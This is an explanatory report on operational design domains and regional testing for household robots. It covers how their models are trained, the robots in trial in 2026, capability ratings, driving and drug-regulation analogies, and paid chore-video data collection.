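# Operational design domains and regional validation for household robots

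## Household robots, their training data and the idea of an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated machine is designed to work. Its maker makes no claim about how it performs outside those conditions. The idea comes from driverless cars, which developers release only for certain roads, speeds and weather. A general-purpose household robot is a robot with arms that is sold or rented to do many different chores in private homes, such as folding washing, loading a dishwasher and picking toys off the floor. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, does one job, and a factory robot repeats one motion in a place built around it.

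If operational design domains were applied to household robots, a maker would have to state which homes its product is for. The maker could also be required to test the robot in a sample of homes from each region before selling it there, meet a minimum reliability in the homes the robot serves worst, and have each buyer's home checked when the robot arrives. These proposals address the concern that robots learn from data gathered in only some homes. A buyer whose home resembles none of them may not find this out until the robot is moving about the kitchen.

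### How the robots learn

To make a robot fold a shirt, engineers usually train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They normally start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, then train it on demonstrations. In a demonstration, a person steers a robot through a chore by teleoperation (remote control, often with a virtual-reality headset) while a computer records the camera images and the movements many times a second. Each record pairs an image *o* and an instruction *l* with the movement *a* that the operator made. Training adjusts the network π until the average error between π(*o*, *l*) and *a* over all the records is small. Because that average covers only scenes in the collection, training doesn't guarantee that the robot will perform well in a scene unlike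 any of them. Its performance there depends on how far the learned patterns happen to extend.

Demonstrations are slow to collect. According to Global Times' *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026), a robot innovation centre in Wuhan, China, employs 40 trainers to operate robots in dozens of practice settings, some of them domestic, and they produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. Video of people doing housework is far more plentiful, but it contains no record of motor commands. The Californian robot maker 1X (2026) has announced a system that can still use such video. A model trained on internet video and fine-tuned on robot data generates a short video of the requested task from what the robot's cameras show. An inverse dynamics model then infers which movements would produce that video. 1X reports that its robot ironed a shirt and opened a sliding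 door this way with no example of either in its dataset. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, classes this design separately, as a "world model". If it performs as 1X describes, gaps in the robot demonstrations will matter less, though internet video may also show some kinds of home more than others.

Coverage is the extent to which training or test data include the kinds of home, object, person and task that a robot encounters in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in those data and the conditions in use. A robot working in a poorly covered home faces a distribution shift, which may or may not be harmful.

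Coverage matters for tests as much as for training. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs and is right about 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. At the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must cover the whole ODD and represent its conditions in the proportions in which they occur.

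The arithmetic in the picture example applies to any machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot puts a pan down correctly in 95 per cent of attempts on built-in hobs and 60 per cent on a free-standing gas ring. A test with 90 attempts on hobs and 10 on rings would give an overall success rate of 91.5 per cent, but a family that owns only a ring would get 60 per cent. If the tester had left rings out, the published figure would have been 95 per cent, and readers would not have known that the robot does worse on rings.

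### What is on sale or in trial in late 2026

The best-known product is NEO, a two-legged humanoid from 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, reported that American buyers would come first and other markets would follow from 2027. In April 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year and plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. Customers had reserved the whole first year's output in five days, but *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, notes that a reservation required only a refundable $200 deposit.

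It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO at home yet. SMARTmania reports that 1X gave robots from the first weeks of production to its own staff to try at home, and that some American customers could expect theirs before the end of 2026. Contrary Research's *1X*, an undated investor profile, describes the company as already starting "initial consumer deployments", but this is weak evidence that a paying household has received a robot. The first owners will get a robot that does only basic chores on its own, with cooking blocked at first. For harder tasks, they can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls the robot remotely. At an early demonstration for journalists, a person controlled NEO throughout, and it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

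Tau Robotics charges San Francisco households $30 an hour for cleaning by one humanoid robot, and had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums in about its first month, according to *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026), a Euronews report from September. The robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, take out rubbish and scrub toilets. Min says they are not autonomous and that a trained operator controls each one. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* instead describes the technicians as supervising an AI that controls the robot, though Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, concedes there that people mostly direct where it vacuums. He also concedes that it cannot climb stairs. The pilot is open to 1,000 households, and Koch plans to reach other American cities and other countries by 2028. However, he told CBS News of the robot's abilities that "we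 are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are", so Tau could not yet write an ODD with much confidence.

San Francisco also has Gatsby, which charges a flat $150 a session for a robot that wipes surfaces and cleans floors by itself and passes trickier jobs to a remote operator, according to Fast Company. According to Shenzhen Government Online, customers in Shenzhen can book a human cleaner and a robot together, with the robot wiping tables and tying up rubbish bags and the cleaner doing whatever needs judgement.

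Accounts conflict over GigaAI's plans in Wuhan for the SeeLight S1, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. Fast Company reported that the first 100 would go to employees' homes, that free deployment in Wuhan would follow in the first half of 2027, and that the robot would reach shops that June at about $15,000. People's Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a Wuhan firm, Hubei Giga World Robot, would send 100 humanoids to ordinary households from the third quarter of 2026, in what appears to be the same project. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported in June that the first 100 had already entered household testing, but the robot it describes preparing breakfast was in a model apartment. Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*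 mentions about 100 orders and mass delivery in the following quarter. Most of these accounts describe a pilot of about 100 robots, but they differ on who lives in the homes. This matters because a company's own engineers are unlikely to live in the same ways as its full range of customers.

The first homes also shape what later robots learn. Tau records its cleaning sessions continuously, trains its models on the footage and keeps it indefinitely unless a customer asks for deletion. 1X also learns from its remote sessions, though owners can refuse to share their data. The training data will therefore cover the companies' earliest markets first. If 1X and Tau keep to their timetables, their robots will reach foreign homes in 2027 and 2028 after learning largely from American homes.

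### What the robots could do by early 2026

It is hard to judge a robot's software from a flat the robot has cleaned, because a remote operator may have been controlling it. Rivière and Denain excluded teleoperated performances and rated what robots could do by themselves, as of February 2026, on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of a task. At the second, "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At the third, "validated in lab", they have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings. The top two levels are pilot deployment and production deployment, and none of the six household tasks reached either.

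| Task | Rating | What robots had shown | Evidence of transfer to new homes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Separate skills, such as grilling meat or making a sandwich; no pasta dish or salad | None |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | The whole task, with spills and water on the leaves | None |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher, wiping, putting things away, but no full clean by one robot | Company claims for some subtasks in unseen homes |
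| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag out; not lifting it from an indoor bin or closing it | Essentially untested |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts, including making the bed, often not at the first try | Company claims for new homes and items |

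Rivière and Denain see the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to apply a skill to new objects and places without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot tuned to one task in one setting, and they advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". The clearest exception in the home is π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. After training on data from about 104 homes, it tidied rooms in homes from which it had no data (roboticists call this zero-shot performance) and did nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. This shows that a robot can carry a skill from one home to another, but not how different the homes can be, since a flat across town and a farmhouse on another continent both count as new. Rivière and Denain add that even for laundry and tidying, the harder kinds of transfer remain unsolved, including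 handling unfamiliar appliance controls and objects in unexpected states, such as a nearly full dishwasher.

These ratings are ten months old, and the field moves quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a bleaker figure, with robots succeeding at 12 per cent of household tasks. That figure appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark, so it is a poor guide to how a robot on sale would perform in a real kitchen.

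### The operational design domain

Engineers of driverless cars faced the same difficulty earlier and responded by limiting their claims to specified operating conditions. The reference text is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote its definition in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Its open-ended list of examples includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One car can have several ODDs, such as one for a motorway feature and another for parking.

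ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying an ODD, sorts the conditions into three groups:

- scenery, meaning the fixed surroundings: zones, the drivable area, junctions, structures such as bridges and tunnels, and roadworks;
- environmental conditions: weather, particles in the air such as smoke or dust, illumination, and connectivity;
- dynamic elements: other traffic, and the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed.

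In a home, stairs and floor coverings would roughly correspond to scenery, and children and pets to dynamic elements. But no group covers objects that the robot picks up, because cars do not pick anything up.

The operational domain is the conditions that the system meets in use, and it may be wider than the ODD. A taxi company can keep its cars' operational domain close to their ODD by confining them to mapped streets and calling them in when it snows. This is harder with a household robot because it stays in the home as conditions there change, such as when a grandchild comes to stay or someone buys a new cooker. Guo Renjie, the founder of the robot company Zeroth, told Fast Company that a robot at home faces "an environment that changes every day".

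An ODD is also distinct from coverage, because the maker writes the ODD and can include conditions that the data does not cover. Under the definition, a company can declare an ODD of "all homes" based on demonstrations from one city. A declared ODD therefore protects a buyer only to the extent that someone has checked it against the training and test data.

### Leaving the domain

J3016 requires an automated driving system to carry out a fallback when it leaves its ODD. The fallback aims to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Under ISO 34503, a vehicle that reaches the border of its ODD must either start a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. J3016 allows the vehicle to leave the ODD briefly when conditions change suddenly, for instance when bad weather sets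 in.

Stopping is not always safe, even on a road. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe. Brettin and colleagues also describe a problem with using remote operators to compensate for a limited ODD. Suppose a car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and an operator steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the automated system is left in conditions it was not designed for. They propose letting a vehicle operate, whether under remote or automated control, only where it can still complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. Although they write about road vehicles, the arrangement they criticise closely resembles the one that 1X and Tau use in homes, where a remote operator takes over chores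 the robot cannot do alone.

A robot holding a pan of hot oil cannot stop safely as simply as a car can. If it freezes, the oil stays at arm's length, possibly over a person, and the burner stays lit. If its motors lose power, the arm may sag and drop the pan, and a two-legged robot may fall too. Putting the pan down is better, but the robot must find a clear, level, heatproof surface within reach, which depends on the same perception and control that may no longer be reliable outside the ODD. The safe action depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby, and it may require several more correct movements.

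The stops that makers have described are simpler. SeeLight S1 is supposed to freeze the instant it touches a child or a pet. Tau's technicians can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the CBS News report that humanoids are heavier than they look, and that one that has fallen may thrash and hit people as it tries to get up. Blocking NEO's cooking functions at first avoids the hot pan altogether, but it also means the robot can't do a chore that many buyers would want done.

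### A Californian robot in another kind of home

In a hypothetical case, a company trains and tests a robot in Californian houses, where it does well, and then offers it to a household in another country. The family cooks on a gas ring, a single free-standing burner joined by a hose to a gas cylinder. They eat sitting on the floor and sleep on bedding they unroll at night, and everyone takes off their shoes at the door.

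The gas ring is a physical hazard. Gas cookers are also common in California, so an ODD that lists only "gas" would include this home. But the robot has not encountered a burner that can slide when a pan knocks it, has a hose the robot could catch on, and may have no device to cut off the gas if the flame goes out. The bedding is a recognition problem. A tidying robot has learned that cloth on the floor is laundry, but in this home a child may be asleep under it. Tau's safe stop in a San Francisco apartment is to lie down on the floor, which is much less safe in a room where people are already lying there.

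A robot can complete a chore safely and still offend the family, for example by rolling in from the yard across the sleeping area, or by carrying shoes to the bedside because its training homes kept them there. A test that counts only finished tasks and injuries would record both cases as successes.

It is unclear whether such a robot would fail here. Physical Intelligence's results give some reason to expect that it could find its way around unfamiliar rooms and fold clothes it had never handled. They are less reassuring about the ring, because Rivière and Denain list unfamiliar appliance controls among the unsolved problems.

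## The case for selling a robot only where it has been tested

One answer to the uncertainty about the Californian robot is a regional gate: a rule that a company may not sell a household robot in a region until it has shown that the robot works in homes there. Nobody appears to have proposed the whole rule for household robots. The position combines ideas that engineers and researchers have put forward separately for AI systems in general, farm machines, mobile robots and warehouse humanoids. In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

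1. Tests of a learned system give evidence only about conditions like those of the tests.
2. Homes differ systematically from region to region, in ways that matter to a robot.
3. Buyers cannot tell whether the tests covered homes like theirs.
4. If the robot fails in an untested kind of home, the harm falls on the people the tests left out.
5. The seller should therefore show coverage of a region's homes before selling there.

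A robot may well work in a country where its maker has never tested it. Physical Intelligence's model, for example, tidied homes from which it had no data. But the maker cannot establish this by inspecting the software. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer can calculate from a drawing how much weight a shelf will hold, but has to test a trained network to find out what it does.

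Selling a robot only where it has been tested makes sense if some household conditions are common in one region and rare in another, as free-standing gas rings and floor bedding plausibly are. Variety within each region is not enough to justify the rule. If Californian homes had every kind of cooker and bed in the same proportions as homes elsewhere, a good test in California would serve for the whole world, and repeating it abroad would only add cost. Data are needed to show how often regional differences would make a robot fail.

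Published results do little to help a buyer. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the American humanoid maker Figure AI has reported 56 per cent whole-task success in 30 homes new to its robot. The company ran the evaluation itself, though it counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. With equal numbers of attempts in each home, a robot that always succeeded in 17 homes and never in the other 13 would score about the same as one that succeeded slightly more than half the time in every home. Demonstrations are even less informative because they can have hidden remote operators, a problem also raised in *The Realistic Pathway to Home* by Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit. A trial period at home would reveal that a robot cannot find the sink, but probably not that it drops a pan once in 2,000 lifts.

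There is some evidence about whom tests leave out. According to *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026), reports of robot deployments come mainly from Western and industrialised countries. The checklist's team, split between North America and Europe, had not yet consulted an expert with a perspective from the global south. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) found that language models meant to govern social robots matched local preferences well in 30.5 per cent of test conditions in English and 31.9 per cent in Spanish, but only 18.8 per cent in Chinese and 17.3 per cent in Japanese. The audit tested moral trade-offs rather than household tasks such as handling pans, and the models did poorly everywhere, so it supports the premise only modestly.

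Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, arguing that adults may take unknown risks in their own kitchens, so a label reading "not tested in your country" would be enough. Defenders of the sales restriction need a further principle that whoever creates a risk, profits from it and can most easily measure it should measure it before exposing others. They can add that a label does not protect the child asleep under the bedding or the guest who never saw the box.

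### What the gate would require

Under the full gate, a maker would declare an operational design domain (ODD) and test the robot in a sample of homes from the region. The robot would have to meet a reliability threshold, set in advance, in the group of homes where it performs worst. The maker would also have to check each buyer's home before the robot could run there.

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines a computing system's ODD as the set of working points (*u*, *c*) that satisfy the design's requirements and constraints, where *c* is a context and *u* is the utility the system provides in it. For a robot, *c* might be a kitchen with a free-standing ring and *u* the share of pans it puts down without a spill. Under this definition, a company could not add such kitchens to its robot's ODD merely by listing them, because each context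 is paired with a level of performance.

How an ODD treats conditions it doesn't mention also matters. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a standard from the vehicle industry. In restrictive mode, whatever the maker doesn't mention is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. A rule that limits sales to places where the robot has been tested would need the restrictive mode, because an engineer who has never thought about floor bedding won't think to exclude it.

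If the threshold were 90 per cent in every group, the invented robot would fail despite its overall 91.5 per cent, because it puts down only 60 per cent of pans correctly on gas rings. The company could improve the robot's work on rings or take rings out of the ODD. If it took them out, the installation check would have to detect a ring in a buyer's kitchen and lock the cooking functions. A company could even pass every test by shrinking its ODD to homes like those in California. The gate would then protect people in other regions, but not many of them would get a usable robot. The regional sample would at least show how many homes the company had excluded.

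The threshold also needs a definition of success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at Xspark AI and several universities in China and Hong Kong, proposes a safe-success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. It also separates safe failures, unsafe successes and unsafe failures. This matters because a robot that refuses every job on a gas ring and one that spills hot oil on every job both have a safe-success rate of zero. A gate would therefore need a limit on unsafe outcomes as well as a minimum safe-success rate.

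### Proposals for machines other than cars

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed using ODDs for AI systems in general. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess their risks in the abstract. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. A developer would likewise assess each intended use separately, considering factors such as the application, the people involved, how harm could arise and the protected characteristics of those affected. Those characteristics include age, disability, caste and religion, and Khlaaf recommends adding geographical and cultural contexts. The assessor multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity. Khlaaf leaves estimating the probabilities to future research, and regional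 tests could supply some of them for a household robot.

Farm machines are closer to household robots than cars are, because they do a job as they move. Felske and colleagues, some of whom work for the farm-machinery maker CLAAS, start from a six-layer description of road scenes: the road, its infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They add a seventh layer for the work process, such as threshing or seeding, then derive scenarios from the layers and check the ODD against them, repeating this until the description is complete and consistent. A kitchen robot would need such a layer too, since chopping onions and carrying soup pose different hazards in the same room. The check verifies the description but doesn't establish whether the machine can work within it. Felske and colleagues also report precedents in mining, where the limits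 for collision-avoidance systems depend on the site, and in a NATO standard for estimating the probability that a vehicle will get across a given stretch of terrain.

*Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the cognitive systems branch of the German research institute Fraunhofer, extends ODDs to trains, logistics and mobile robots, and suggests that all AI systems may need one. It describes a trade-off between open surroundings and automation. Driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages can be highly automated because their surroundings are restricted, whereas machines in open surroundings generally need human monitoring or must move very slowly. A mobile warehouse robot's ODD can require that people stay out of its work area. The maker of a household robot can't require this, so on Fraunhofer's account it would have to restrict something else, such as the robot's tasks,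 the objects it handles or its speed.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* comes closest to supporting a rule that robots be sold only where they have been tested. The survey calls the operational design domain (ODD) a useful precedent but considers a label such as "indoor operation" too broad. It says a robot's stated limits should cover its tools and payloads, the classes of object it may handle, the workspace, how near people may come, the types of task and the supervision available. Before each requested task, the system would check current conditions and then allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer it to a person. It would keep checking while the robot works, which is stricter than a single check at installation. However, the survey assumes no universal performance threshold, and its scale of trustworthiness levels is meant for comparison and research rather than certification.

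The survey's list of limits does not include region, but a list for cars by Koopman and Fratrik does. Their list includes deployment to several countries, and social norms as well as traffic laws. Hawkins recommends it as a starting point in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York. The EU's AI Act also refers to the geographical setting in which a system will operate.

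Agility Robotics would restrict robots by type of site, whereas Waymo has opened its driverless taxi service city by city. Agility plans to keep its humanoids in factories and warehouses, moving and stacking containers, while it gathers data and lowers costs, and to enter homes later. It argues that a robot that works 95 per cent of the time is unacceptable in a home, and it wants makers to calculate the risk of injury and have third parties validate the result. Agility has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells to industry and its rivals are already taking orders from households. Years in warehouses may also teach a robot to keep its balance around people, but it will not encounter a gas ring or a sleeping child there. Requiring tests in each region before robots are sold there would address that gap.

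### Bridging studies for medicines

Medicines regulators have long had to decide whether evidence from one population holds in another, and they often asked companies to repeat much of their research locally. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common rules for drug approval, wanted to avoid this duplication and addressed the question in *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as E5.

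Under E5, a company submits its foreign trial data, and the regulator in the new region first checks that they meet its own standards. It then considers whether the results will carry over, which depends on intrinsic factors, such as genes, and extrinsic ones, such as medical practice. A drug is more likely to behave differently in a new population if its effect rises steeply with the dose, or if the body clears it through an enzyme that varies genetically. If there is doubt, the company runs a bridging study, a limited study in the new region to check whether the foreign results on efficacy, safety and dosage hold there.

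If the results are similar, the regulator can rely on the foreign data. If patients do about as well on a different dose, the regulator can often accept the data with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company needs further trials. ICH expected one bridging trial to be enough in most cases, and none to be needed for an insensitive drug entering a region with similar medical practice. To detect serious side effects that occur in about 1 per cent of patients, it suggests a sample of about 300, which gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one case. A robot maker could likewise keep its Californian results and run a smaller set of trials abroad, covering the ring, the bedding and whatever else differs.

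ICH's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017), known as E17, goes further and favours a single trial in several regions at once. The company assumes that the drug works alike everywhere and enrols enough patients in each region to judge whether that assumption seems sound. ICH considers it impractical to require a statistically significant result in every region, because the trial would become too large. Companies may pool similar regions, such as Canada and the United States, or pool patients across borders who share a relevant trait. ICH treats region as an indicator of other, often unknown, causes of differences in response. For example, patients in one country may respond better only because their disease is more severe.

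By the same reasoning, a robot maker could group all homes with free-standing rings, wherever they are, but only once it knew that rings matter. Sampling by region is most useful before anyone knows which features of a home cause trouble, because it brings in features that nobody thought to list.

### The delay in Japan

Requiring local trials can keep medicines from patients. Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA, has acknowledged that requiring additional Japanese trials may delay access to drugs developed abroad and has led some companies to abandon development in Japan. *Drug Lag and Associated Factors for Approved Drugs in Korea* cites several Japanese studies that associated local-trial requirements with longer delays than global trials. According to Endpoints News' *Japanese pharmaceutical regulations under review to resolve drug shortages*, the requirement was especially awkward for drugs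 from start-ups, which often ran their early trials entirely overseas and licensed the drug to a large company. If that company then needed a phase 1 trial (a small study, mainly of safety) in Japanese volunteers, it might delay the global trial or leave Japan out. The health ministry announced in December 2023 that such studies are "not needed" as a general rule, according to Pharma Japan's *Japan Officially Drops Japanese PI Requirement before Global Trial Entry* (2023).

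A robot maker that must test in each region before selling there could make the same calculation and skip small or poor countries. Disabled and elderly people there, who might benefit most from help at home, would then not get the robot at all.

Defenders of local evidence can reply that trials were only one cause of the delay. Mochizuki and Maeda (2026), in *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products*, report that in March 2023, 86 drugs approved in both the United States and the European Union had not entered development in Japan. Of these, 72 came from emerging companies or were for rare diseases or children. They also cite uncertain revenue under Japan's pricing system and the fall in the country's share of the world drug market, from about 25 per cent in 1998 to 4.4 per cent in 2023. Local trials also vary in speed. *International oncology drug approvals for multiregional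 or single-country clinical trials*, a systematic review, found a shorter median time to approval for bridging studies than for multi-regional trials. Standalone local trials had the longest median, but there were too few of them for a firm comparison with multi-regional trials.

Local evidence has also mattered to safety. The cancer drug gefitinib has caused a serious lung disease more often in Japan than overseas, according to reports cited in *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs*. But such cases seem to be uncommon. Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty (2026), in *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*, cite a study of 620 drugs approved in the United States between 2008 and 2023. Ethnic differences in how the body processes the drug were listed on 6.5 per cent of the labels, but only 0.6 per cent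 listed differences in efficacy and 1.6 per cent in safety. They conclude that there is rarely a scientific reason to require local patients in trials. The team includes staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, which would save money if regulators agreed. Labels also list only differences that somebody looked for.

One of their exceptions shows how hard it is to draw the regions. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a certain gene variant. Between 10 and 15 per cent of people in southern China and Taiwan carry the variant, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in Japan and Korea. A trial in Tokyo would probably have missed a danger that is far more common in Taipei, even though both cities are in East Asia.

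China has a conditional rule for drugs that a robot regulator could copy. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* describes requirements from 2020 under which a company must run a bridging study if ethnic sensitivity to a drug is a concern or has not been investigated. The regulator can reduce or waive local studies if investigators find no sensitivity and the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the general population. Under a similar rule for robots, a maker that showed its machine works equally well on different floor coverings and in rooms of different sizes would not have to repeat those tests in each country, but it would still have to test the machine with gas rings.

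The low figures for medicines are a poor guide to how often robots would fail abroad. Human bodies share most of their biology, but kitchens have nothing comparable in common. Drugs also stay the same after approval, while a robot's maker may update its software every few weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence for one configuration may not hold after a material change. A gate modelled on E5 would therefore need a rule for which updates require new regional tests. Otherwise, a robot could pass and be running untested software two months later.

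## The case for broad training and release under supervision

Most developers of household robots attribute failures in unfamiliar homes to training data that were too uniform, and they expect more varied data to fix the problem. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation to new settings and objects the biggest challenge in robotics. Figure's *Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem".

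If advocates of this approach are right, a company can get most of the variety it needs in its training data by paying people in many countries to film their chores. It can then release the robot early, with a person ready to take over by remote control, and collect whatever data the films lacked from the first customers' homes. On this view, barring the robot from a country until it passed tests there would hold back some of the data that would make it work there.

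### Index

Figure spent four months testing a phone app that pays people to film themselves working, then launched it publicly as Index in August 2026. It had first tried buying footage, but found that vendors could not supply the quantity, variety or quality it needed. By the launch, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times, and more than 44,000 were contributing each week. Contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million. New video was arriving at a rate of about 43,000 hours a day.

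At that rate, even rare things would appear in many hours of footage. If one minute in a thousand showed a free-standing gas ring (a hypothetical share), contributors would upload about 43 hours of footage of gas rings a day.

Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different environments in every 1,000 hours of Index. That is slightly more environments than the 104 or so homes used to train π0.5, though an environment in Index can also be a restaurant, a factory or an office. Multiplying 116 by the total hours would probably overstate the number of environments, because contributors keep filming in the same kitchens and later hours add fewer new ones. The number of contributors has grown faster than the amount of video, which helps. In September, Леви gave Figure's latest numbers as over 86,000 people a week and about 35 minutes of video per second in *Подход Figure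 строится на предварительном обучении*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Figure processes the uploads in five stages. Software first rejects clips with poor technical or visual quality or unsuitable content. Human analysts then audit samples from individual contributors for fraud. Next, software converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar clips, and discards any segment too close to one that Figure has already accepted. It rebalances the rest using task quotas and clusters of embeddings, which reflect differences that task names don't show. Finally, it adds captions at several levels of detail.

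The third stage should favour unusual homes because it discards repetitive footage, such as thousands of near-identical clips of someone wiping a worktop, and would probably keep a clip of a pot on a gas ring. But Figure describes no quota for countries or types of home, and its announcement does not break down the videos by country. Although there were downloads in 108 countries, most of the footage could still come from a handful of them.

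Before Index, Figure had a narrower source of training data. *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield Asset Management, which owns over 100,000 homes worldwide, to record people going about their day in Brookfield's buildings. After training on this video alone, with no robot demonstrations, Figure's robot could walk through a cluttered room to the fridge when told to. This is easier to learn than cooking because the network only had to choose how the robot should move and turn across the floor.

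### Where people film their chores

The worry about a robot from California assumes that its training data come mainly from Western homes, which is becoming doubtful for paid video. Companies are paying people across India to record their housework, according to Hadid's *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (2026). Exame's *Figure paga pessoas para dobrar roupa e lavar louça* (2026) describes Index contributors in Brazil. Micro1, a Californian firm that sells such footage, receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, according to Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*.

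Wages explain much of this. Yang puts pay at $5 to $20 an hour depending on the region, and some people earn less. The Straits Times' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes a woman in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, a little over $3, for each hour of video from her own kitchen. She works for Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States. A robot trained on her videos may have more training data from Tamil kitchens than a buyer in Chennai would expect from where its maker is based.

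However, footage from India does not always show an Indian home. Objectways also runs a studio with mock apartments, where staff film themselves doing chores. The company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours to give its clients variety. One graduate there records about 90 four-minute videos a day of herself folding a towel on nearly every part of a bed. A dataset could list those hours under India even though they show one room and one person's way of folding.

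Some buyers will also pay more for footage of American homes, even though the hourly wage in the United States can be three times that in India or Vietnam. Ravi Rajalingam, the founder of Objectways, told CNN that 90 per cent of his customers are in the United States, and that they expect Americans to buy humanoids first. "The India kitchen is very different from the US kitchen", he said, and how much variety a company needs depends on where it will put its robots first. The supply of footage seems to follow low wages and expected sales, so a small country with high wages and few expected early buyers could end up with less footage than Tamil Nadu.

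Robot demonstrations can be collected only where somebody ships and maintains the robots, such as the practice rooms in Wuhan and the apartments that Tau cleans in San Francisco. A company could therefore have human video from a hundred countries but robot data from only two.

### From human hands to robot arms

How much this imbalance hurts depends on what a robot can learn from recordings of people. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested this with π0.5 in a 2026 conference paper, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. People repeated a chore while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the movement of the head and of 17 points on each hand, and converted the hand's path into the kind of movement command a robot arm uses. The team then trained π0.5 on an equal mix of this human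 data and robot data from the most similar task. Each test included something that appeared only in the human data.

The human data helped in every case. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying the top of a dresser from 25 to 50 per cent. Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour, which no robot demonstration had covered, rose from 57 to 78 per cent.

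Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with models that had seen less varied robot data during pretraining, the broad first stage of training. Adding human video did not help models pretrained with none of the robot data or with a quarter of its variety. On the dresser task, it did not help even at half the variety, and may have done harm. The gains appeared at three quarters and grew further when the team added data from other types of robot. In models with less varied pretraining, human and robot scenes produced quite separate patterns of internal activity. These patterns overlapped in models with more varied pretraining, which suggests that the network had begun to represent human hands and robot grippers in similar ways.

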